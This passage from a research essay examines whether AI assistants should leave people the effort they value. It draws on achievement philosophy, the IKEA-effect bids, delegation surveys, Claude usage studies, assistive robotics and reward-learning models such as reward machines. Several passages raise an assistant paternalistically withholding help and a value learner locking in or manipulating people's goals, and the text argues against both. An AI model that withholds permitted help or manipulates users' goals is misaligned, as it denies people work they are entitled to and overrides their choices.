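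Hobbies show that people sometimes seek out difficulty, but not that difficulty is always valuable, because hobbyists choose which difficulties to take on. Someone who loves kneading dough may hate scrubbing the tin. Portmore's explanation fits hobbies at least as well: people enjoy challenges and develop their abilities through them, but they get neither benefit from long rows of easy sums.

If effort is what makes something an achievement, very talented people are at a disadvantage. Hirji discusses a violinist who plays a very difficult Paganini caprice with no effort. On Bradford's account, this is an achievement by the standards of violinists in general but not *for him*, or else his real achievement was the years of training. Hirji finds neither answer satisfying. If the violinist injured his wrist just before the concert, he would have achieved less than if he had played, although his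 training would be the same. He may also be proud of his playing because the piece has become easy. Hirji therefore prefers the view that an achievement tests the limits of one of a person's capacities, such as musical skill or willpower.

Von Kriegstein raises a similar objection with an example from swimming. By Bradford's measure, an Olympic gold was no more of an achievement for Michael Phelps than swimming a mile within an hour would be for a child of eight or nine. He also raises the case of flow, in which people are so absorbed that they work extremely hard without having to force themselves. A program that took pauses and deletions as signs that someone valued the work would make the same mistake, because it would infer that the most fluent writers valued it least.

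### Whether automation takes achievement away

Some philosophers argue that automation opens an "achievement gap" at work. In their view, achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful, and an achievement is greater if the result is more valuable, if it owes more to the person's contribution and less to luck, if it took her more effort or time, and if she chose freely to pursue it. Automation may leave her as free as before, but it tends to reduce the other factors, even for people who keep their jobs.

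A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm no longer does any planning. A mechanic who maintains the robots in a car factory keeps the line running but doesn't make cars. People in charge of a machine may also accomplish less themselves. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, computed its own moves, so its programmers can't claim them as theirs.

Lee retired in 2019 and said that he would not be at the top even if he became the number one. Neither Bradford's nor Dunkle's account of difficulty supports his despair. Bradford cares about effort and skill, and Lee's games took as much of both as before. Dunkle compares people only with other people. But Lee had lost the chance to be the best player. When a machine becomes the best, people who play to be the best lose more than people who play because the game is hard.

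One objection to the argument is that automation can make work more demanding as well as less. Ride-hailing drivers no longer have to find customers or plan routes, but many spend longer at the wheel to earn a decent wage. Defenders reply that extra hours of this kind don't make a greater achievement, just as extra trips to the library don't. Another objection is that many great achievements belong to teams, so a worker whose role has changed can still share in the result, though this may be little comfort to someone whose part in it is now marginal.

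The weakest step is the empirical prediction that most people will end up with lesser tasks, which could turn out to be wrong. A programmer who no longer writes routine code may attempt something that used to be far beyond her, and work just as hard at it. Or people may achieve things outside work, in sport, art or family life. AI can do much of that for them too, but no employer will make them use it.

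### What people will pay for their own work

According to Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, people do best when they can satisfy three basic needs: autonomy (the sense of acting willingly and in line with one's own values), competence (the sense of being effective) and relatedness (the sense of being connected to other people). Autonomy doesn't require doing things alone or making every decision. A woman who gladly lets a program correct her spelling is acting autonomously, while one who writes unaided because her therapist insists may not be. So the theory gives no general reason to offer less help, but it does give reason to ask whether she took the help willingly and still feels capable afterwards.

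Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, measured how much more people will pay for something because they made it. In their simplest experiment, 52 students either assembled a plain IKEA storage box or inspected one that was already assembled, and then bid for it. As in the Zurich lottery task, a random draw set the price, so nobody could gain by bidding more or less than the box was worth to them. The later experiments used origami, small Lego sets and the IKEA box again:

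| What people bid for | Average bid |
|---|---|
| IKEA box they had assembled | $0.78 |
| Identical box, already assembled | $0.48 |
| Origami they had folded | $0.23 |
| The same origami, bids from other people | $0.05 |
| Origami folded by experts, bids from other people | $0.27 |
| Lego set they had built | $0.84 |
| Lego set they had built and taken apart | $0.43 |
| Lego set they received ready-built | $0.32 |
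| IKEA box they had finished (later experiment) | $1.46 |
| IKEA box they had to leave two steps from the end | $0.59 |

Students who assembled the box bid 63% more for it on average than those who didn't, although the boxes were identical and could not be customized. The origami folders valued their own work almost as highly as other people valued the experts' work. They may have been fooling themselves about its value. When 14 more students folded cranes, they guessed that the average student would bid 21 cents for them, about the same as their own bids. Other people had offered 5 cents for amateur work.

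In the Lego experiment, 118 people worked in pairs and bid on their own set and their partner's. Those who had built a set offered twice as much for their own as for their partner's, a gap of 42 cents. Among those who had built their set and then taken it apart, the gap was 14 cents, not statistically distinguishable from zero. This second group had handled the bricks the longest, so Norton and colleagues doubt that the extra value comes from touching a thing or getting used to owning it. They attribute it to effort combined with the good feeling of completing something.

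The bids for unfinished boxes fit that explanation. People who had to stop two steps early had all the parts and could easily have finished at home, but they bid less than half as much as those who had finished. Keen do-it-yourselfers bid somewhat more than others, and finishing the box seemed to raise everybody's bids. With only 39 people in this experiment, a difference in how much finishing mattered to keen do-it-yourselfers and to everyone else could easily have gone unnoticed.

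All of these bids were for cheap objects, and most of the bidders were students. An unfinished box is also a slightly worse thing to buy. More importantly, Norton and colleagues asked what people would pay for the product once the work was done, not whether they would choose to do the work. Someone who would pay an extra 30 cents for a box she had assembled might have paid a dollar to avoid assembling it. The researchers also did not test what happens when a helper does the last two steps, the case that matters most for an AI assistant.

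A designer could also exploit the effect. Norton and colleagues recount that when instant cake mixes appeared in the 1950s, housewives resisted them because they made baking too easy, so manufacturers changed the recipe to require the cook to add an egg. The mixes then caught on, probably for several reasons. An assistant that left its users a token step might likewise make them fonder of the results, but a step as small as adding an egg is not an achievement.

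### Effort that feels bad and pays off later

In 2018 Inzlicht and others described an "effort paradox" in which people usually treat effort as a drawback and avoid it, yet also value things more because of the effort involved, and sometimes seek it out. Norton and colleagues cite research finding that even rats and starlings prefer food they have to work for. However, a 2024 meta-analysis by David and others found that mental effort is generally unpleasant.

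These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people can dislike effort while it lasts and still value the result. Participants in the IKEA study bid after their work had produced something. Norton and colleagues mention a survey in which people rated their jobs among their least pleasurable activities and also among their most rewarding. If an assistant asks the letter writer how things are going while she is working on a hard paragraph, she may well ask for more help than she will be glad of the next day.

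The gratitude-writing study hints at a similar split between enjoying the exercise and feeling that the text is one's own. The helper that only asked questions may have preserved that sense of ownership better than autocomplete did, because questions help writers get started but leave them to find the words. Feeling less ownership doesn't necessarily make someone worse off, though, and with only one short exercise it is hard to tell whether the people who accepted more suggestions lost anything they would miss.

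The evidence is strongest that effort makes people value a result more when they get to finish the work. Most of the extra value disappears if they have to stop early or undo it. Hobbies and the gratitude study suggest, less firmly, that people want to put effort into the part of a task they chose it for and would happily give up the chores around it. The storage boxes show that even dull work can make people fonder of the result, but this is no reason to think they wanted to do the dull work. A 30-cent difference in bids is much too weak as evidence to justify an assistant withholding help with such work for people's own good.

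## How much help people want from AI systems and robots

Designers who don't want to decide for people how much effort is good for them can ask people how much help they want, or look at how much they already use. The two methods seem at first to give different results. In surveys, people say they would fairly often let AI do most of a task, but in chat logs they usually seem to stay in charge.

### What people say they would hand over

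Wheeler and colleagues, who invented Maya, surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. Each person read nine short task descriptions, one from each of nine areas of life, such as travel, creative work and personal finance. Software picked each task at random from the five in its area. In all, the survey had 45 tasks and collected 2,601 answers. For the main question, people supposed that an AI system could do the task completely and said how much of it they would want the system to do.

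Most answers fell between the two extremes, with 17.7% "a little", 25.6% "a moderate amount" and 25.8% "a lot". The rest were split between "none" (16.0%) and "the entire amount" (15.0%). People wanted the most automation for travel and communication, which both averaged about 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. They wanted the least for mental health and emotional support, which averaged 1.5, with nearly a third answering "none". Personal finance divided people, with 17.0% wanting to hand over everything and 18.7% wanting to hand over nothing.

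Learning came third, with an average of 2.26, and had the fewest refusals of any area (9.7%). People who said they wanted AI to do "a lot" of the task probably meant a lot of tutoring, since a program can't learn Spanish for them. One of them asked for a language teacher that would adapt to their level and track their progress. So a high score for automation doesn't always mean that people want to do less themselves.

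Everyone who wanted at least some automation also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Of the usable descriptions, 66.2% asked it to help, suggest or explain, and 48.0% asked it to carry the task out, with some asking for both. For appointment scheduling, 76.8% wanted it to act for them. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work but people keep the important decisions. One participant wanted the AI to find a suitable time but get approval before booking it. Yet only 8.8% of the descriptions explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. The question didn't ask who should decide, so many people may have assumed they would have the final say. Still, the evidence that people want help is much stronger than the evidence that they want to keep the right to decide.

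The respondents were also unusually comfortable with AI. All of them had used it, 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, and more than half used a language model every day. The general public would probably hand over fewer tasks to AI. But nobody in the survey tried a working agent, and people might hand over more after watching one do a chore well.

### Trust and the worry about losing fulfilment

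Wheeler and colleagues also looked for what goes with a wish for more automation. For each task, people rated how much they trusted an AI agent to do it, and how worried they would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI could do it fully. A statistical model then estimated how the wish for automation changed with each answer:

| What the person reported | Difference in wish for automation (0–4 scale) |
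|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent, per point | +0.473 |
| Wanting the AI to take the lead, per point | +0.200 |
| Having used AI for this task before | +0.164 |
| Worry about lost fulfilment, per point | −0.077 |
| Expecting to save money, per point | +0.074 |
| Effect of the task on own well-being or identity, per point | +0.012 (could be zero) |
| Privacy concern, per point | +0.003 (could be zero) |

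Each coefficient holds everything else in the model equal. If two people differ by one point only on trust, the model predicts that the more trusting one will want 0.473 points more automation. The predicted difference in desired automation between people with the lowest and highest possible trust is therefore about 1.9 points, compared with only 0.3 for the same range of worry about fulfilment.

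The coefficients don't show what causes what, so they are not enough to conclude that designers should work on trust and not worry much about fulfilment. People may want to hand over a task because they trust the AI, or they may say they trust it because they want to be rid of the task. Good experiences with AI could also lead people both to trust it and to want to delegate. To find out whether trust makes people delegate, researchers would have to vary trust, for instance by giving some people, chosen at random, an agent with a better record.

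The coefficient for fulfilment may also be too small because the model controls for how people feel about AI taking the lead. Suppose a man who loves planning holidays doesn't want AI to take the lead because he worries it would spoil the fun. The coefficient leaves out the part of his worry's effect that works through that feeling. The coefficient could also be too large, if people who dislike AI for other reasons mention fulfilment because it sounds like a good reason.

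The survey didn't measure an achievement preference directly either. Someone can love writing letters without worrying that AI will make life less fulfilling, because she can go on writing them. People who had done a task before rated how they felt about doing it, but the model doesn't use those ratings. It also gives worry about fulfilment the same weight for cancelling a subscription as for creative work. An average effect of −0.077 could come from a strong effect on a few tasks and none on the others, and an assistant would need to know which tasks those are.

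### What people hope for and fear

Open-ended interviews let people raise tasks and worries that a questionnaire might not list. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews with 80,508 users of Claude, the company's AI system, in 159 countries. For one week in December 2025, a version of Claude asked users what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, then asked about the hope behind the answer. Claude also sorted the answers.

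The largest group (18.8%) wanted AI to take over routine work so that they could concentrate on harder or more meaningful work. Another 11.1% wanted time for family, friends, hobbies or rest. Many people who first talked about productivity wanted it for some other purpose. An office worker in Colombia said that AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. A German said that AI should do the windows and the dishwasher "so I can paint and write poetry", and complained that it was currently the other way around. These people want to hand over some tasks to make time for others that they want to do themselves. A program that inferred their preferences only from how gladly they delegated office work could easily offer to take over the cooking and poetry as well.

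When the interviewer asked users how AI could develop in ways that went against their values, 21.9% raised a concern that Anthropic classed under autonomy and agency. Only unreliability (26.7%) and jobs and the economy (22.3%) came up more often. The category also includes AI that makes decisions without oversight and employers or governments that force people to use AI, so the figure isn't the share of users with an autonomy preference. A student in Japan described a concern closer to the subject. They felt that Claude was deciding where the line between them lay, and that even their own answer wasn't their own opinion.

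People also worried about losing skills or the habit of thinking (16.3%) and about AI replacing creative work or a sense of purpose (11.7%). These groups overlap because people could raise several worries. The same share, 11.7%, complained that AI was too restricted, including some who found it paternalistic. An assistant that withheld help for its users' own good would give these people another reason to complain.

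Whether people choose to use AI may also matter. Among tradespeople, 45% said they had learned something with AI's help, and only 4% had seen thinking skills decline. Teachers were two and a half to three times as likely as the average person to have seen such a decline, presumably in their students. Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people choose to learn. That would fit self-determination theory, but teachers may also notice declines that tradespeople would miss, because their work involves observing how well people think.

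All these people had found Claude useful enough to keep using it, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears, so the results probably lean towards enthusiasm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in what people want from AI, and it used its own model to conduct the interviews and interpret the replies.

### Who leads when people work with AI

At work, people may not be free to choose how much they delegate. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) examined workers' wishes for 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. It introduced the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

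| Level | How the person and the AI divide the task |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI does the task alone |
| H2 | The AI needs a little human input to do its best |
| H3 | The two are equal partners and do better together than either alone |
| H4 | The person leads, and the AI needs their input to succeed |
| H5 | The AI cannot work without continuous human involvement |

According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary, workers most often wanted an equal partnership. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. They may have wanted this extra involvement for its own sake, but they may also have known about difficulties that the experts overlooked, or feared for their jobs. Unlike the lottery experiments, the survey could not separate such practical reasons from a preference for autonomy.

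*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scale to how people actually used AI in 249,834 conversations on Claude's website over two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, an AI model labelled each conversation and the researchers saw only totals for groups of conversations. The person led in 72% of conversations (H4), and the AI worked alone or with little input in 18.2% (H1 or H2).

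The share of AI-led conversations depended heavily on the task. It was 58.7% for making slide presentations and 53.3% for converting documents between formats, where mistakes are usually easy to spot and fix. For personal medical guidance it was only 4.9%, but that figure is weak evidence of what patients want, because a chatbot can't give anyone medical guidance until they describe their symptoms.

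Shao and colleagues conclude that people mostly keep ownership of their work. But in 41% of the conversations, the user asked for the entire result at once, which is the lowest score on their measure of how far users broke their work into steps. They describe this as a sign that users see the chatbot as something to delegate to.

A conversation labelled human-led may be a failed attempt to delegate. Suppose the letter writer asks for a complete letter, sees that it gets the family holiday wrong, and spends six messages correcting it. She tried to delegate everything, but the labelling model could well class the conversation as human-led. Its instructions define that level as one where the AI requires human input to complete the task, and they don't mention whether the person wanted to give that input.

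About half of the conversations (49.7%) contained some difficulty or misunderstanding, most often because the user left something out and the model filled the gap incorrectly. Users were also less likely to use the output unchanged when mistakes would be more serious. They did so in 21% of the lowest-stakes conversations but only 13% of the highest-stakes ones, and high-stakes conversations were nearly twice as long. People may want more control over important work, or they may just need to check it more carefully.

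The labels may also be unreliable. Shao and colleagues tested the instructions for each label on only ten conversations from another dataset, where the model at first agreed with human judges 56% of the time. They then rewrote the instructions until the model agreed with the judges on all ten. Because they tuned and tested the instructions on the same conversations, the perfect score doesn't measure how accurate the labels are on the other quarter of a million conversations.

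### Comparing stated wishes with use

In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, respondents wanted AI to do a lot or all of the task in 40.8% of answers, whereas AI mostly worked on its own in 18.2% of Claude conversations. This difference doesn't show that people hand over less than they say they want to, because respondents were asked to imagine a system that could do the whole task. Claude users had a chatbot that could misunderstand them and often couldn't act outside the conversation.

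The logs also leave out people at both extremes. Shao and colleagues had no data from Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent products for longer tasks, which they say account for a large and growing share of AI use at work. Someone who wants to hand over a whole project will probably use one of these, so the 72% is likely too high an estimate for all use of Claude. People who choose to write every letter themselves don't appear in the logs either. Surveys do include them, and 16.0% of the answers in this one were that AI should do none of the task.

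A log reflects what people want, but also what the system can do and how its makers designed it. If models improve and the share of human-led conversations falls, people may have the same preferences but less to correct. A designer who trained an assistant on today's logs to keep people involved might therefore preserve the corrections people would most gladly stop making.

### What robots do to the sense of agency

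With a robot arm, researchers can set the exact amount of help and see how people react. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people steer an arm towards objects with a joystick while a program helped. The program mixed the two commands:

movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

The person steers alone when α is 0, and the robot chooses the direction when α is 1. The person always controls the speed, and the arm stops when they let go of the joystick. If the person pushes the joystick to the right while the robot steers straight ahead, then with α at 0.5 the arm moves diagonally, 45 degrees away from where the person pointed it. If both steer straight ahead, the arm goes straight ahead at any value of α, and the person may not notice any help.

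People tried different settings without knowing which was which, then rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". These ratings measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling what happens. When the robot helped more, people felt less agency and the arm took shorter paths, so a stronger sense of agency tended to go with a longer path (a correlation of 0.52).

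People could then set α themselves with a dial. They chose almost full automation in 20.3% of the 192 attempts and no help in only 4.7%, although people who cared mainly about feeling in control should have turned the dial down. In another 53.6% the average setting was at or near 0.5, where the dial started, and in two thirds of all attempts nobody touched the dial after the arm began to move. So most of these settings reflect the default more than a considered preference. Still, they show that people will sometimes accept a weaker sense of agency in exchange for an easier task, even when they have been told that time doesn't matter.

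It may be possible to help people without weakening their sense of agency. Collier and colleagues found that the sense of agency was lower when the robot arm moved at a larger angle to the direction in which the person had pushed. A robot can calculate that angle as it moves, and could yield to the person when the angle grows too large. In some attempts with a lot of help, the path was nearly ideal and people still had a fair sense of agency.

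It also matters who is behind the automation. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four household robots to 21 people and asked how much in control they would feel using each. From the answers they built a model that gives these ratings on a five-point scale:

| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user controls it remotely | 3.4 |
| It acts by itself after the user has taught it | 2.5 |
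| It acts by itself as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A hired professional controls it remotely | 1.4 |

Both robots in the middle of the table act by themselves, but people expected to feel more in control of the one they had taught than of the manufacturer's. Yang and colleagues conclude that outsiders' involvement reduces the sense of agency more than automation does. This fits the lottery experiments, in which people paid more to keep a choice from another person than from a coin. But the robots also differed in other ways. Users could take over the robot they had taught by using a controller, and the manufacturer's robot could start chores without being asked. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

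People's choices also depended on the task. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they preferred the two robots that act by themselves. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching medicine after surgery, most preferred the robot they would control themselves. One participant wrote, "I only trust myself here", which is a concern about results. But for playing board games with a sick mother, one person preferred a robot they could teach because it would represent them better, however well the other robots played. The participants were mostly young, educated women imagining robots they had never used, so their rankings only suggest what might matter.

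People who depend on such robots may have different preferences. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, who put in less effort with a fully automatic arm but were more satisfied on average with one they controlled manually. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) tested a robot that feeds people pieces of fruit with a fork. Ten people with severe mobility impairments used it in the laboratory, and eight others watched videos. In one version, the user chose how the fork picked up the fruit, and how and when it approached the mouth. In others, the robot made one of these choices.

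The study found no statistically significant preference for either kind, but it had too few participants to rule one out. Participants with greater impairments gave higher ratings on the questions about control and effort, but those ratings don't show that they wanted the robot to do more. The participants' comments are more informative. One participant with quadriplegia wanted to give a single command and then have the robot "decide everything else" except the speed. The same person said that everything they could do on their own was very important to them, and that eating was a huge part of it. These wishes are compatible because, for this person, eating on their own meant eating without a caregiver. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also quote a user who wanted to eat quietly with nobody around. If a designer measured these people's independence by how many of the robot's movements they chose,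 a robot that asked them about every bite would seem to make them more independent.

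## Building a model that can represent a wish to do things oneself

The person who wanted to eat without a caregiver and the woman who wanted to find her own words for a letter both cared how a result came about. Many value-learning systems can't represent such a wish, however long they observe the person, because their designers defined a reward function that leaves it out.

### Why the end result is not enough

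Suppose a woman has to give a speech at her sister's wedding. She could write it herself, or a program could write exactly the same words for her. If the reward depends only on the end state, which here is the text, both options earn the same reward, and the Boltzmann model gives each a 50% probability. Even if she chose to write it herself a hundred times, the system would learn nothing from her choices, because every candidate reward function gives each of them the same 50% probability.

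Designers often add a penalty for effort, which makes the problem worse. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that learn when people push a robot's arm onto a better path. Its penalty for a correction has one part that depends on the arm's path and another that grows with the square of how hard the person pushes. This model can represent someone who pushes because she dislikes the path, but not someone who would like to move the arm herself. That is a reasonable simplification for a robot carrying cups. A system that made the same assumption about the wedding speech would expect the woman to prefer the program's identical text every time.

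A complete description of the end state would distinguish the two cases, since in one she remembers writing the speech and has crossed-out drafts in the bin. Russell defines preferences over complete futures, which include such facts. But a designer has to choose a much smaller description, usually just the text on the page or the position of the arm.

### Rewards for actions, histories and records

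The simplest remedy is to attach rewards to actions. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) lets the reward depend on both the state and the person's action. A sentence that the woman types could then be worth more to her than the same sentence from the program. This adds few values for the system to learn. If the speech has 40 sentences, and either she or the program writes each one, there are at most 80.

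However, a reward for the current action can't depend on what happened earlier unless the state records it. Suppose the woman wants to write exactly one half of the speech and doesn't mind which. She should then prefer that the program write the second half if she wrote the first, but prefer to write it herself if the program wrote the first. A reward that depends only on the text so far and the next action can't represent both preferences.

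Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some preferences don't fit any reward of this type, called Markovian. One example is the preference that an agent always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in small artificial worlds, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets didn't fit any Markovian reward, and fewer fitted when the acceptable behaviours differed more from one another. Their algorithms can check efficiently whether a given preference fits, but the designer has to think of the preference first.

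*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for three more kinds of preference. One is modal preference, which depends on what could happen as well as on what does. For example, someone who wants to keep a veto over a program but never expects to use it has a modal preference.

The most general remedy is to give a separate reward to every possible history. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis mention such a utility in a footnote, for someone who collects gold coins in a maze and gets nothing for them unless she finds the way out. Jeon and colleagues also define rewards over whole sequences of events, but the events are the robot's movements, so the person's own work would count only if the designer added it. But if either of two writers could write each sentence of a 40-sentence speech, there are about 1.1 trillion possible histories, and nobody makes enough choices to teach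 a system the value of each.

A good compromise is to keep a short record of the history and base the reward on it. If the woman cares only about how many of the sentences are hers, the record has 41 possible values. Computer scientists call one version of this a reward machine, a small memory that changes when certain events occur. *RM-VLM* (2026) explains that a reward that depends on history becomes Markovian once the memory counts as part of the state.

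| What the reward depends on | Values to learn about authorship | A wish it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| The final text | 0 | None about who wrote it |
| Who writes each sentence | 80 | She wants to write the jokes |
| How many sentences she wrote | 41 | At least half should be hers |
| How many she wrote, and for how many she chose the content | 1,681 | She wants to choose the stories but not word them |
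| The whole history | About 1.1 trillion | Any pattern of authorship |

The fourth row has separate entries for deciding and doing because people often want to keep one and hand over the other. Some participants in Wheeler and colleagues' survey wanted proof that an agent had done what it was supposed to, and the same record could provide it. For a robot arm, a designer could add an estimate of how much in control the person feels, such as the angle that Collier and colleagues measured between the person's push and the arm's movement.

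The designer still has to define the entries. If the program offers three stories about the sister and the woman picks one, it is unclear who chose the content. The designer must settle such cases before the system can learn from them.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows that a system can in principle work out for itself what to record. The method looks for pairs of histories after which someone behaves differently in the same situation. The memory must differ between the two histories, so the method searches for the smallest memory that separates all such pairs. To guarantee success, it needs histories as long as the number of states times the square of the largest number of memory states allowed. For a patrol task with 16 states and a four-state memory, that is 256 steps, although six were enough in practice.

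In one of their block-stacking tasks, more than 1,000 memories fitted the behaviour. Once the robot had either completed or ruined the task, nothing it did could change its reward, so it moved at random in both cases and the observer couldn't tell from its later behaviour which had happened. Similarly, a woman who has given a speech may go back to her normal life whether or not she wrote it. The method also assumes that the observer knows exactly how likely each action is after each history, which nobody knows about a real person. *FORM* (2025) warns that learning reward machines quickly becomes infeasible as the number of memory states or observable events grows.

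Designers will therefore probably do better to write the record by hand. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much practice this might save. An algorithm given the structure of the task in advance needed about a hundredth as much practice as the best published alternatives, and in one case about a thousandth. But those figures are for learning to act in small simulated worlds, and inferring what a person wants may not become easier by the same amount.

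### A wedding speech in numbers

Suppose now that the program writes better speeches than the woman does. She can write alone, write with its suggestions, or delegate the whole speech:

| Option | Quality | Cost of her effort | Her share of the work | Quality minus effort | The same plus 8 × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| With suggestions | 8 | 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 10.8 |
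| Fully delegated | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

She chooses the suggestions. The system considers two models of what she wants, both with β = 1. In the first, she cares about quality minus effort. The Boltzmann formula then gives her choice a probability of

exp(6) / [exp(2) + exp(6) + exp(9)] = 0.047

This model expected her to delegate, with a probability of 95%. The second model adds 8 times her share of the work, and gives her choice a probability of

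exp(10.8) / [exp(10) + exp(10.8) + exp(9)] = 0.619

Suppose the designer initially gave the second model a 20% chance of being right. Bayes' rule multiplies 0.2 by 0.619 to get 0.124, and 0.8 by 0.047 to get 0.038. The second model's share of the total is 0.124 / 0.162, so the system's belief in it rises to 0.77. If she had delegated the speech instead, that belief would have dropped below 0.03.

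One choice has this much effect partly because the weight of 8 falls between 5 and 10, the range in which suggestions are her best option. Below 5 she should delegate, and above 10 she should write alone. A more careful system would assign probability to many possible weights, so her choice would be weaker evidence that she cares about her share at all. She might also distrust the program and expect its speech to be worse than a 9.

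### What the system concludes without the extra term

If the designer leaves out the woman's share, no positive weights on quality and saving effort can make suggestions her best option, because the delegated speech is better and takes less effort. The system then has to attribute her choice to something else.

The system could infer that she chooses badly. If it keeps the same values and adjusts β, the best fit is about 0.04, which gives her choice a probability of 0.336, barely above the one in three for a random pick. It would then have little reason to use her later choices as evidence either.

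Or it could keep β at 1 and adjust how much quality matters to her. The best-fitting weight is then zero, which gives her choice a probability of only 0.117. If the system allows negative weights, the best fit is about −1.1, which raises the probability to 0.214 but means that she *wants* a bad speech. A program that drew either conclusion might quickly write her a careless speech next time, although she cares about quality and wanted to do much of the writing.

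Bobu and colleagues treat a low β as a warning that the system's list of candidates may be incomplete. Their robot moves cups from a shelf to a table, and it can consider efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. They gave it a simulated demonstration that kept the cup away from the person's body, although the robot could not consider distance from the person. The robot spread its belief almost evenly over its candidates and gave them all very low values of β. A robot could respond to this result by stopping to ask what the person meant.

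Bobu and colleagues also suggest that a robot assisting people should discard any correction it can't explain and carry on with the task. That may be sensible if someone has bumped into the arm. But if the woman keeps taking the speech back from the program, this rule would make the program ignore the best evidence it has of what she wants. The warning can also fail to appear because, as Bobu and colleagues point out, a system with many candidates may explain an unfamiliar wish fairly well with one of the wrong ones and treat whatever is left unexplained as noise.

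### Whether a good predictor would learn it anyway

The alignment researchers Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano debated whether designers need to add a preference for autonomy. Taylor had sketched a "value-learning sovereign", an AI that learns people's values from their behaviour and then acts on them independently. She noticed that an AI that had learned only people's current goals would have a reason to stop those goals from changing, even though someone applying for a job today may want a different career next year.

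Taylor argued that people don't want this because they also want to keep their autonomy. She imagined that the AI's model of how a person sees the world could include an entry for how much autonomy the person has. Futures in which the AI manipulates people should then score low on that entry. But she thought it unwise to assume that an AI would work out such a complex concept correctly, so she wanted researchers to model it explicitly.

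Christiano doubted that this would help. He thought the preference was too messy to define simply, and that it could influence the AI only through its effects on what people do. For example, people reject plans that would take away much of their autonomy, and they don't lock in their current goals. A model that roughly reproduced their behaviour would have to predict this, whether or not anyone had explicitly included autonomy in it, and a model that couldn't would probably be useless for anything else too.

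Taylor agreed that a system able to learn abstract preferences would also learn the wish to do things oneself. She still wanted a reason to think this preference was among the hypotheses the system could consider, especially if its designers had built it to learn fairly concrete wishes. By the end, she and Christiano both treated autonomy as one case of the more general problem of whether preferences learned in familiar situations carry over to unfamiliar ones. Christiano was pessimistic about that as well.

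The wedding speech shows why this is difficult. Suppose the system had first observed the woman with an older program that was equally good at suggestions but could write full speeches only of quality 3. Both models would predict that she would choose suggestions, with a probability of 94% under the first model, which lacks the extra term, and 69% under the second, which includes it. If she did, the system's belief in the second model would fall from 20% to 16%. When the new program arrived, the first model, which fit the old data better, would assign a 95% probability to her delegating. More observations would help, because with the old program she would write alone about 31% of the time if she fit the second model, but 2% of the time if she fit the first.

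Christiano is probably right that a flexible predictor doesn't need a definition of autonomy, as long as it has seen people in situations where autonomy affects what they do. Chatbot raters who only compare finished answers are never in such situations. Taylor's worry applies fully to any system that chooses from a short, handwritten list of possible rewards.

### Learning only the nearer goals

Christiano also suggested a way to make the task smaller. He distinguished *ambitious* value learning, which tries to find out everything a person wants, from *narrow* value learning, which looks for the goals and instrumental values behind what she is doing now. An ambitious learner would have to handle questions on which people are unsure or inconsistent, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. A narrow learner could concentrate on clearer goals, such as keeping effective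 control of the AI systems one uses or understanding better what one wants.

A narrow learner can keep asking questions as circumstances change, so it needs to guess less about what people would want in a very different world. Christiano admits that this may not be enough once machines can make much better long-term plans than people, although he thinks it would take us further than it first appears. The system would still need a reliable idea of what counts as meaningful control.

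This approach suits a writing assistant, which could learn, without a theory of the good life, that the woman wants the final say on which stories she tells about her sister. But she could keep that control even if a program wrote every word, so a narrow learner would need to treat her doing part of the work as a separate goal.

### How far a slightly wrong model can lead

A missing term is one kind of misspecification. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general way to study misspecification. They call a system's model of a person robust to a particular misspecification if the reward function it leads to is always close enough to the true one, for example by ranking all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

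Some mismatches are harmless. If the system assumes β is 1 when it is really 2, it infers values twice as large as the true ones but keeps them in the same order. In the speech example, though, adjusting β doesn't help because the rest of the model is wrong.

Other small errors can do much more damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if they rank all ways of behaving in the same order, 1 if the order is reversed, and 0.5 if the two rankings are almost unrelated. If the system is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to, the reward function it infers is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from her actual one. A system that misjudges how good a speech she expects the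 program to write makes a similar error, and may mistake her distrust of the program for a love of writing.

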